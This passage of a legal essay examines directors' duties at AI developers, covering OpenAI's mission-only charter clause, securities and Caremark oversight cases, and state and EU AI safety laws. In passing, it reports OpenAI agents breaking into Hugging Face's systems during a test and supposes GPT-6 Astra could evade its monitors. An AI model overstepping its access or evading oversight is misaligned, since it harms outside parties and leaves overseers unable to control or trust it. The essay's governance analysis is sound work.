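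Any of these plaintiffs would have to prove what the directors considered. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause, citing the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. Those incidents are evidence of poor security, but they do not show that the board weighed investors' interests or made the relevant decisions. Minutes recording the directors' reasons would be better evidence, but the directors would keep those minutes themselves and could leave out a commercial motive they wanted to hide.

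### The Ben & Jerry's objection

Fried and Reiter think directors with this much freedom could harm both investors and the mission. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to a board controlled by independent directors, who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021, despite Unilever's objections, the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel.

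Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Ben & Jerry's directors had harmed Unilever's investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023.

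Two companies are not much evidence, and the Ben & Jerry's dispute was about politics rather than a dangerous product. Fried has also been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. A six-week safety delay costs far less than a boycott and ends on its own. But the objection applies to a board that holds back a model while competitors release similar ones, because investors lose revenue and the public may be no safer.

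Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's present directors to go that far. OpenAI presumably chose them to behave differently from their predecessors, and its engineers could take a project elsewhere if the board blocked it. The Foundation's directors also decide how to spend the money it gains when the company's value rises. Fried and Reiter think the board may well be tempted to put profit first instead, and that the attorneys general might then lack the means or the political strength to stop it.

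### A six-week delay that costs $400 million

Suppose an AI company has a new model ready to launch. If it waits six weeks, it will lose $400 million in profit, but its engineers will finish a filter to stop people from using the model to attack hospitals' computers. The safety staff estimate that the filter would cut the chance of a major attack from 6% to 1%. Such an attack would cost $20 billion, of which the company would bear $2 billion through lawsuits and lost customers.

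The filter lowers the chance of an attack by five percentage points. On average, that saves the company $100 million (5% of $2 billion) and everyone else $900 million (5% of the remaining $18 billion).

Under an ordinary charter, waiting would cost shareholders $300 million more than it saved them. A board that accepted these figures and waited only to protect the hospitals would be in the same position as Craigslist's directors. But the figures are guesses, and waiting would pay for itself if an attack cost the company $8 billion rather than $2 billion. Directors could reasonably expect a loss that large, believing that governments would restrict the company's products or that large customers would leave for good. If they honestly reached that view after studying the question, a court would not replace their estimate with its own. The board may therefore either wait or launch, provided that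 launching is legal.

Under a public benefit charter, the directors can count the other $900 million directly. They can record that a delay is bad for shareholders and that they chose it because it prevents more harm than it costs. They may instead launch, perhaps because they doubt the estimates or the model would help many people during those six weeks. Section 365 would probably protect either choice if the directors had studied the risk and had no conflict of interest.

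Under the mission-only clause, the directors could not count the shareholders' $400 million and would have to compare $1 billion of expected harm with the good the model could do for humanity in six weeks. They should normally wait, unless an early launch would prevent even more harm, for example by helping hospitals find and fix their weaknesses. If they argued that the mission needs the $400 million, they would be hard to believe, because the company can raise billions at a time.

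Suppose the directors launched anyway, and the minutes showed that they did it to meet a sales target. The charter protects only directors who comply with the clause. A court could treat a knowing violation as bad faith and make the directors pay damages. Under an ordinary charter, the same minutes would be evidence that the board was doing its job.

### What investors can do

Investors who dislike a delay can usually vote for other directors. At OpenAI Group this power is weak, because only the Foundation appoints directors. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, but the Foundation can immediately fill the seats with people it prefers. If votes are proportional to the shareholdings of October 2025, Microsoft has more than a third of those outside votes, so the other outside shareholders could not remove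 a director without its support.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors could use this power against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. Fried and Reiter think the power has "little bite". The threat of removal might still influence a director who wanted to avoid a public fight, even if the Foundation would choose the replacement.

Shareholders can also inspect company records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, however few shares they hold. They need a proper purpose, and if they want to investigate wrongdoing, they must show a credible reason to suspect it. Since Delaware amended the law in 2025, they can usually get only formal records, such as minutes and board papers, not emails or chat messages. Shareholders could learn from those records whether directors saw the safety results before a launch, but they may find nothing if managers settled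 the matter in private messages.

The next step is a derivative suit. The shareholders who bring it must have owned shares when the alleged wrong happened. They must also either ask the board to sue or explain in detail why at least half of the directors could not judge that request fairly. Any damages go to the company. A derivative suit over the six-week delay would almost certainly fail under all three charters if the directors gave a sensible reason for waiting. Shareholders have a better chance against directors who knowingly broke the law or ignored clear warnings.

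### Misleading statements about safety

Investors may do better by suing over what a company told them. Federal securities law, mainly section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 10b-5, forbids false or misleading statements about facts that matter to people buying or selling shares. It covers private companies too. Investors must show that the company lied or was reckless about the truth, that they relied on the statement when they traded, and that they lost money as a result.

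Specific claims, such as the refusal rate OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra, carry the most legal risk. Investors would have a strong case if a company invented such a figure and they lost money when the truth came out. Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vague promises such as "safety is our priority", because reasonable investors do not rely on them.

OpenAI's statement that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk is an opinion. In Omnicare v. Laborers (2015), a case about share-offering documents, the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut its basis. A company that called its safeguards sufficient without mentioning that its own safety staff had concluded the opposite could be liable, even if its chief executive sincerely disagreed with the staff.

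Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle allegations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, over its statements about the safety of the 737 MAX. After one of the planes crashed in 2018, the company publicly assured people that the model was safe. The SEC later alleged that Boeing already knew that the plane's flight-control software posed a continuing safety problem. Boeing settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

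These laws compensate investors for bad information, but they do not compensate people injured by the product or require a safe release. They may also encourage companies to say less. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Supreme Court held that staying silent does not violate the main part of Rule 10b-5 unless the silence makes another statement misleading. A developer that publishes no test results therefore gives investors fewer statements to challenge than one that publishes them all. Separately, under Delaware law, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly give shareholders false information.

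### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the SEC for an initial public offering (IPO) (ABC News, 8 June 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Sam Altman then called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

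EconoTimes reported that by 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately in the meantime. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. A company in that position has a strong reason to launch products on time.

A listing would let many more shareholders sue OpenAI Group's directors, though it would not by itself change what the directors owe. They would still have to balance interests as a PBC's board, and the mission-only clause would still govern safety and security. Once a PBC lists on a national exchange, shareholders can sue over how the directors balance those interests if they own at least 2% of the company or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At OpenAI's target valuation, the minimum would fall from $25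 billion, which is 2% of the company, to $2 million. A pension fund or a wealthy individual who thought the company was taking too many risks could meet that minimum alone.

OpenAI would also have to publish a prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, and then report regularly on its business and risks. It would probably have to warn that its directors can ignore shareholders' interests on safety, which would make it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told. People who buy shares in an IPO can sue over a serious misstatement in the documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors can escape liability if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statements. A director of a listed OpenAI would therefore have a personal financial reason to check its claims about safety testing.

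Investors would also find it easier to sue over later statements. Courts generally presume that investors in a public market relied on a company's important public statements, because the share price reflects them. Thousands of investors can therefore sue together without each proving what they had read. A delayed launch could cut the share price within minutes, and directors and staff who own shares would see what it had cost them.

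Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that, after a stock market listing, the Foundation will keep its power to appoint and remove directors and the Safety and Security Committee will keep its contractual rights. The Foundation's power comes from its special Class N shares. Under the California agreement, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to any charter amendment that would materially reduce their rights.

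## When does failing to oversee a release break a director's duty?

When managers release a model without a board vote, the directors make no decision for the business judgment rule to protect. If the model then does serious harm, shareholders could argue that the directors breached their duty of oversight by failing to monitor the managers. This duty is also called the Caremark duty, after the 1996 case that established it.

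### Two ways to fail

Caremark International, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million over allegations that it had illegally paid doctors to send it patients. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Under a 1963 Delaware decision, directors could mostly wait until something made them suspicious before looking for wrongdoing. Chancellor William Allen thought that was no longer enough, and wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for bringing problems to their attention. He also thought the directors would probably have won, and he approved a settlement that gave the shareholders no money.

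Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's rule in Stone v. Ritter (2006). Directors break it if they never set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings, which lawyers call red flags. The case was against directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties because employees did not report suspicious transactions. The directors won because the board had a compliance system and received regular reports from it.

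In both situations, shareholders must prove bad faith. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, explained that the directors must have known they were not doing their job, so gross negligence is not enough. Because the Supreme Court made oversight part of the duty of loyalty, an exculpation clause does not protect directors who fail in it, but in exchange shareholders must prove the directors' state of mind.

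Judges also worry about hindsight, because after a disaster someone can find a document in almost any large company's files that looks like a warning. Few people would join a board if each such document could cost them their savings. But a rule that punishes only conscious neglect might reward directors for learning as little as possible. The first part of the test limits this, because a court can treat the lack of any reporting system as evidence of bad faith.

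### Why most claims fail

An oversight claim is usually a derivative suit, so the shareholders must first show that at least half of the directors could not judge the claim fairly. They normally do this by showing that those directors would probably be liable themselves. They must show this for each of those directors, with specific facts, before they can question anyone under oath.

Delaware judges have often called a failure-of-oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, according to Sidley's *Board's Good-Faith Oversight of "Mission Critical" Risks Insulates Directors from "Caremark" Claim*. Courts refused to dismiss five such cases in the three years from 2019, which led some lawyers to wonder whether the standard had loosened. Yehonatan Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, studied every Delaware oversight case since 1996 and concluded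 that the doctrine is far more prominent than its legal effect justifies.

The claims that do survive usually settle for large sums. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) reports that the case over suspiciously large opioid shipments by the drug wholesaler Cencora settled for $111 million. A board therefore has good reason to avoid even a claim it would probably win at trial.

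### What the boards of Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing lacked

Blue Bell Creameries makes little besides ice cream. In 2015 it recalled all of its products after an outbreak of listeria bacteria killed three people. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, obtained the company's records and sued. According to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, he alleged that managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak and that the board's minutes mentioned none of them.

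The lower court dismissed Marchand's suit, reasoning that he was complaining about how well Blue Bell's reporting system worked, not showing that the company had none. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in an opinion by Chief Justice Leo Strine. According to JD Supra, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular process for hearing about it from managers and no schedule for discussing it.

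Blue Bell answered that it had complied with food regulators' monitoring requirements, but the court held that this did not show that the board was monitoring anything. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's rule that a judge may infer bad faith if a board made no effort to inform itself about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation". Lawyers now call such issues "mission-critical". Food safety is mission-critical for an ice cream maker because the company cannot stay in business if its products poison people.

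An AI company's safety framework could be inadequate for the same reason. It may require managers to test every model and write a long report, but that shows only that the managers have a system. The board needs its own system, which could include a committee responsible for reviewing severe risks, a deadline for receiving test results, and a rule about which results managers must report immediately.

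Clovis Oncology's board did have an oversight system. The company had no drug on the market and depended heavily on an experimental lung cancer treatment called Roci. Under the rules of its clinical trial, a tumour counted as responding only if a second scan confirmed that it had shrunk. Managers reported a response rate of about 60%, which included unconfirmed responses. The confirmed rate was roughly half that, and the company's shares fell by about 70% when it disclosed the confirmed rate in 2015.

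Clovis's directors had discussed Roci regularly and had seen reports suggesting that managers were breaking the trial's rules. The shareholders alleged that the directors did nothing about it, and Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights allowed the claim to proceed in October 2019. Blue Bell's directors, by contrast, had heard too little. An AI company's board would be in a similar position to Clovis's if it knew that managers were publishing a refusal rate that left out successful attacks.

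Boeing's shareholders alleged both failures after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had not properly explained the software to pilots or regulators.

In her first Boeing decision, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2021) described a board with five committees, none of which was responsible for aircraft safety or mentioned it in its charter. A former director had observed that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. Several airlines, including Delta and Southwest, already had board safety committees.

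The board's conduct between the crashes supported the second part of the claim. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the court found the shareholders had adequately alleged that the directors ignored red flags after the first crash. Even if a board learns that a product is dangerous only when it fails, it then has to investigate the cause.

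Boeing had given the shareholders more than 44,000 documents before they filed their complaint. Zurn held that if those documents contained no evidence in the directors' favour, she could reasonably infer that none existed. So a board that discusses a model's risks only in informal calls may later be unable to show that it discussed them.

The Boeing lawsuit settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, paid to the company, and Boeing agreed to reform its board. It created an independent Aerospace Safety Committee, split the roles of chief executive and chair, and promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

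### The second Boeing case

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737-9 MAX at about 15,000 feet. The plane landed safely, with minor injuries to seven passengers and a crew member. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to make a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and the same judge, Zurn, dismissed the case on 13 August 2026.

By then Boeing's board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Its new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and it had a procedure for hearing about serious incidents within 24 hours if possible. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) contrasts this with the board of 2018, which had no safety committee and no regular safety reports.

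The shareholders used the new reports against the directors, filling 95 pages with items from board papers about inexperienced workers, defective parts, missing records and tools left inside aircraft. They described nearly all of these items as red flags. Boeing's lawyers replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Zurn agreed that the shareholders were treating good reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

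Zurn held that a red flag must be clear enough that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty, and must resemble what later went wrong. Reports about tools left inside planes were not red flags for missing bolts. The closest thing to a red flag was probably "stamping", in which workers wrongly certify a step as complete. Managers told directors that the problem had not meaningfully improved between 2021 and 2023. But they also reported new training, better tracking and a search for the causes, so she found no red flag that required the board to step in.

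That part of the ruling favors directors. A board can apparently hear for two years that a safety problem is not improving and still avoid liability if managers describe their efforts to fix it. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, also think the decision may narrow directors' liability. Wachtell Lipton (2026), the law firm of OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, calls the decision a welcome reminder that the law requires a good-faith effort, not perfection.

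For an AI company, the similarity requirement could be decisive. Suppose a committee does nothing after learning that a model sometimes gives dangerous answers about chemistry, and a year later a thief steals the model's weights. The chemistry report would not be a red flag for the theft. A report that the company had repeatedly failed security tests probably would be, if the problem was serious enough and nobody was fixing it.

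### When no law was broken

In 2020 SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks, discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in one of its updates. As many as 18,000 customers had installed the update, including US government agencies. Shareholders sued, alleging that the company had used the password "solarwinds123" and that two board committees responsible for cybersecurity had not reported on it to the full board for about two years.

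Cybersecurity was mission-critical for SolarWinds, but Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock still dismissed the suit against its directors in 2022. The directors had not let the company break any law. The board had committees to oversee cybersecurity, and one of them had received a briefing on cyber risks. Glasscock thought the committees had done a poor job, but not that they had acted in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision in 2023.

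Delaware courts distinguish between business risk and legal risk. In her 2026 opinion, Zurn quoted an earlier court's summary: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." The business judgment rule lets directors decide how much to spend on preventing attacks by weighing one cost against another, but it does not let them choose whether to obey the law.

A release that helps a criminal attack a hospital would resemble SolarWinds, because the criminal would have broken the law but the company might not have. In a ruling that Sidley discussed in April 2026, the court explained that oversight concerns a company's own compliance, not the detection of misconduct by outsiders, even where the company has a lot of money at risk. Shareholders suing over the hospital attack would have a much stronger case if a statute had required the company to test the model or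 report the danger, as some AI safety laws now do.

The charters of safety-mandated companies might weaken this defence. SolarWinds' directors could choose how much risk to accept in pursuit of profit, but under the mission-only clause, OpenAI Group's directors don't have that choice on safety and security. Shareholders could therefore argue that a severe safety risk at OpenAI is not an ordinary business risk. The company would answer that a charter is not a law, and that choosing the best way to serve a mission also requires judgment. That answer seems right for most close decisions, but it would be weak if directors knew managers were putting revenue first and let them continue.

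The defence would be even harder for the OpenAI Foundation's directors, because a dangerous release threatens the nonprofit's purpose. An attorney general, not a shareholder, would probably have to make that argument.

### Two trials without a ruling

Meta's directors could not rely on the SolarWinds defence, because their company was already under a legal order. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to get users' permission before sharing their data. Data from millions of users still reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for violating the agreement, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors' Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025).

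Shareholders accused the board of repeatedly failing to stop the violations, and of agreeing to a bad deal with the FTC to protect Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, from personal liability. They wanted Zuckerberg and other directors to repay the company at least $7 billion. The trial opened on 16 July 2025 and ended the next day, when the two sides announced a settlement. In April 2026 the court approved a $190 million payment, less than 3% of what the shareholders had sought. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that insurers will pay it. The judge never ruled on whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

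KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that the settlement also included policy changes. There was no ruling, so other boards learned little about the limits of a director's duty and mainly learned that an oversight claim is expensive even when insurers pay.

Blue Bell's case went through a full trial from 24 February to late March 2026, almost nine years after Marchand filed it. He died in 2022, and his estate took over the case. On the third day of trial, Andy Kollman, a Blue Bell vice president, testified that the company had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further testing and let the ice cream go on sale (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026).

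The former chief executive, Paul Kruse, said that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports. He described monthly board meetings with detailed minutes and an "open door" policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). If that is accurate, the directors had opportunities to hear about listeria, although an open-door policy does not help much if the chief executive is the person with the bad news. Marchand's case is that the directors made no arrangement to ensure that they would hear about it.

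Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors "highly probable", though their testimony about how warnings reached the board had drawn skepticism from the court. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling. A ruling could be the first detailed guide to what proves bad faith at trial, as opposed to what is enough to get a case to trial.

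### Four releases

Suppose an AI company's testers find that a new model can break into hospital computers. The company releases it with weak safeguards, and criminals use it to shut down several hospitals. What the directors owe depends on what they knew and what they did about it.

**The board was never told.** If the board had no system for hearing about dangerous test results, it would be in the same position as Blue Bell's board. Shareholders would argue that safety is mission-critical for a company whose product can cause mass harm, and their case would be strong if the law required the missing tests or reports. If the board had a working committee and managers hid the result from it, the directors would probably not be liable, because they cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received. The managers might be liable, because officers have an oversight duty within their own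 areas.

Many real cases would fall in between. A committee might receive full reports on every public release but hear nothing about models that the company uses only internally. Courts give directors a lot of freedom to design their oversight systems, so such a gap is not bad faith by itself. It would look much more like bad faith if directors knew about the gap and left it open after an accident.

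**The board received a report and asked no questions.** Shareholders would probably lose this case. If the directors received a 60-page report a day before launch and the minutes recorded no questions, a judge might well call that careless, but the exculpation clause would protect the directors from damages for carelessness. The shareholders would need to show that the report contained a warning so clear that the directors must have understood it. A sentence on the first page stating that the safeguards did not work would be far better evidence than a table in an appendix.

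The Caremark test also refers to a "sustained or systematic failure", so a board that received a similar warning before every launch and never asked about it would be harder to defend than one that stayed silent at a single meeting.

Directors who saw a warning and approved the release with reasons are the safest from liability, even though they knew the most. If they asked the testers how an attack would work, limited the model to vetted customers for two weeks and recorded why they thought the remaining risk was acceptable, a court would not ask whether they were right. Zurn's 2026 opinion cites earlier decisions that reject complaints about the timing or success of a board's response to a red flag.

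This gives directors a good reason to read safety reports instead of avoiding them. It also means that directors can reach a terrible decision, document it well and not be liable. Reasons they invented afterwards would not protect them.

**The board approved a release that broke the law.** If the directors knew the release was illegal, the shareholders would not need to prove that the reporting system was inadequate or that there were red flags. A 2011 Delaware case concerned Massey Energy, a coal company that lost 29 miners in an explosion. The shareholders alleged that its chief executive had knowingly flouted mine safety laws to save money. The court held that directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly causing it to seek profit by breaking the law. Robert Rhee, in an October 2026 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, treats such conduct as a form of bad faith distinct from a failure of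 oversight.

A board breaks its duty if it chooses to break the law and pay a $1 million fine because delaying the release would lose the company $400 million. The business judgment rule does not protect that choice, even though it leaves the company with more money.

Directors who honestly believed the release was legal are in a different position. Delaware courts do not infer bad faith merely because directors were wrong about the law. Because AI safety statutes are so new, directors will often be able to point to a lawyer who told them a doubtful reading was reasonable. That advice would be much less convincing evidence of good faith if the lawyer had warned them that a court would probably disagree, or if they had consulted several lawyers and relied only on the answer they liked.

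### Would courts apply the duty to AI risks?

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). One later case is a fiduciary-law challenge to Meta's plan to raise capital for AI (CLS Blue Sky Blog news list, November 2026), but it concerns financing, not whether a board neglected a dangerous model.

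Lawyers mostly agree that the test will stay the same. *Red Flags Everywhere!*, advice to directors from the law firm MoFo, applies the existing rules directly to AI: regular reports, a named person responsible for each risk, and minutes that show the board asking questions and directing action. Lawyers disagree about whether a catastrophic AI risk can count under the test when the company has broken no law.

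In the SolarWinds case, Glasscock left open the possibility of "an extreme hypothetical" in which directors handled a business risk in such bad faith that they would be liable. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that AI might fit this exception because some of its possible harms are so extreme. It also says that voluntary standards could show that a board had a duty to act. On that view, a company's published safety framework could partly take the place of a missing law.

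Shareholders could also point to how courts define a red flag. Zurn quoted one definition, a sign that a company "was violating the law or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". The words "or otherwise" seem to allow for a disaster that breaks no law. But a 2024 decision she also quoted, involving the credit bureau TransUnion, requires "legal violations so obvious and material that disregarding them amounts to bad faith". The two standards conflict in the case that worries AI safety researchers most, a legal release with a small chance of killing many people.

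The stricter formula is more likely to prevail. Glasscock observed that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, and the second Boeing decision relies heavily on the same distinction. The stricter formula is also more practical for judges, who can tell whether a company filed a required report but have no obvious way to decide whether a 1% chance of disaster was too high for a model that might also speed up medical research.

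Still, the distinction protects boards most where the possible harm is greatest, since legislators have had little time to regulate the newest dangers. It also makes the duty depend on how quickly legislators act. A board that knowingly lets managers ignore the developer's published framework is permitting a legal violation if a law requires the developer to follow it, but may only be making a poor business decision if no such law applies.

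Pierluigi Matera, who teaches corporate law, writes in *Algorithmic Oversight* that companies increasingly use AI to detect misconduct, so a flaw in the software can prevent a warning from reaching the board. He thinks directors do not need to understand how the software works, but they do need to check that someone tests it. Evidence that the monitoring has stopped working can itself be a red flag. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he notes that a fall in alerts may be as worrying as a rise.

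Matera writes about companies that buy AI, but his point applies even more to companies that build it. Directors who knew that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors could not treat a month without alerts as proof that the model was behaving well. They would need to ask how often the monitors miss something and who would tell them if that rate rose.

The agent incidents of 2026 may be a better basis for a lawsuit than misuse by customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, no outside criminal was involved, so the company could not easily argue that it had merely failed to detect someone else's misconduct. It could still argue that nobody intended the break-in, and that directors cannot knowingly permit something they do not expect.

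That argument would be weaker the second time. Boeing's directors were most exposed to liability for what they did after the first crash, when they knew one of their planes had failed and could have asked whether others would. A board that has heard about one break-in is in a similar position before it releases another agent. OpenAI's pause in training, its stricter security rules and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra would help its directors show that the company took the warning seriously. These steps would help more if the minutes recorded that the board had asked for them or checked that they worked.

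Even then, someone would have to sue. Shareholders need at least a 2% stake to sue over how a public benefit corporation balances competing interests, but that minimum probably would not apply to an oversight claim, so an employee with a few shares could bring one. OpenAI has no public shareholders yet. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each for a stock market listing in November 2026, according to a Financial Times headline in the CLS Blue Sky Blog list. People who first bought shares then could bring a derivative suit over later releases, but not over releases from that summer, because they did not own shares at the time.

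## What do AI safety laws add to the board's duties before a release?

Delaware courts forgive bad business decisions far more readily than deliberate lawbreaking, so directors' duties before a release depend partly on whether an AI safety law covers it. Until 2026, an American developer that ignored its own safety framework usually broke no law, only a promise. Doing so is now illegal in California and will become illegal in New York and Illinois.

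The three states' laws share most of their wording. Their main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI and Anthropic both qualify. The European Union's AI Act has its own rules, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with them.

| Law | Duties begin | Needed before a release | Internal governance | Maximum fine |
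| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Published framework; transparency report by launch day | Framework describes it; directors see anonymous staff reports every quarter | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | Framework describes it; no specific role for directors | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
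| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Disclosure statement and transparency report; framework from 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit of internal controls | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and its code | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Under the code, a framework and a report to the EU's AI Office | Under the code, the company assigns responsibility for severe risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

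### California makes the framework binding

Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and "comply with" it. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reviews safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, uses outside testers and makes sure its staff follow the process. It covers catastrophic risks, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. To count, the incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

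SB 53 sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and no official approves them. A developer could release a dangerous model without breaking SB 53 if its framework allowed the release and the developer described the risks honestly.

By launch day the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Releasing a model to a few customers first does not postpone this duty, because the law exempts outside access only when its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Directors who want to use the report in their own review need a draft well before launch.

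A company that makes an important change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. This seems to let managers loosen a rule, release a model under it the next day and explain the change four weeks later. A board can prevent this by requiring its own approval for any change that affects a model awaiting release.

SB 53 requires companies to give directors some safety information, but it does not require the board to approve the framework or a release. The company must give employees who work on severe risks a way to report dangers and violations anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share those reports and its responses with directors and officers, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in them. Directors who have received such a report would struggle to claim later that they knew nothing. But a quarterly report could easily arrive too late. For example,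 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a month after first warning about it. A board can ask the company to share any report about an unreleased model immediately.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework that describes the company's practices "in detail". Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement naming the company, its main owners and its contact people before deploying a model in New York. The filing is not a safety review, and the penalty for missing it is $1,000 a day. The state office that receives it can add reporting rules, so a board may have more legal requirements to check there in the future.

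Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it goes significantly further than the other two laws because it requires independent audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

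The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report any important departures from the law's requirements, including the requirement that the company follow its framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real power. A part-time board rarely gets independent evidence of this. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so shareholders could read about a failure without first demanding the company's records.

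The audit happens once a year and checks whether the company followed its rules, not whether the rules were strict enough. Directors still have to decide for themselves whether to release a particular model. But if an auditor finds that staff skipped a required test, the directors have a written warning before the next launch.

### Who decides, under the European code

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies may show that they comply by following the code of practice or in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

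The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further than SB 53 in one respect. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they determine that its severe risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, though they write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves. They must finalize their framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and they must send the AI Office a report on the model before its market release.

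That report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what could make that reasoning fail and how the company made its decision. The AI Office should therefore learn more about how OpenAI decided to release a model like Astra than the public learned from the announcement.

The code's eighth commitment concerns responsibility for risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model document from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, divides this into defining responsibilities, providing enough resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. Under the code, a supervisory body, such as a board or an independent council, should oversee the executives and teams who manage the risks. The code does not require that body to vote on each release. A company could comply by having managers decide on releases and a board committee with enough time and staff check their work.

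### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman described as the company's first to reach "High" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking precautions, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced functions.

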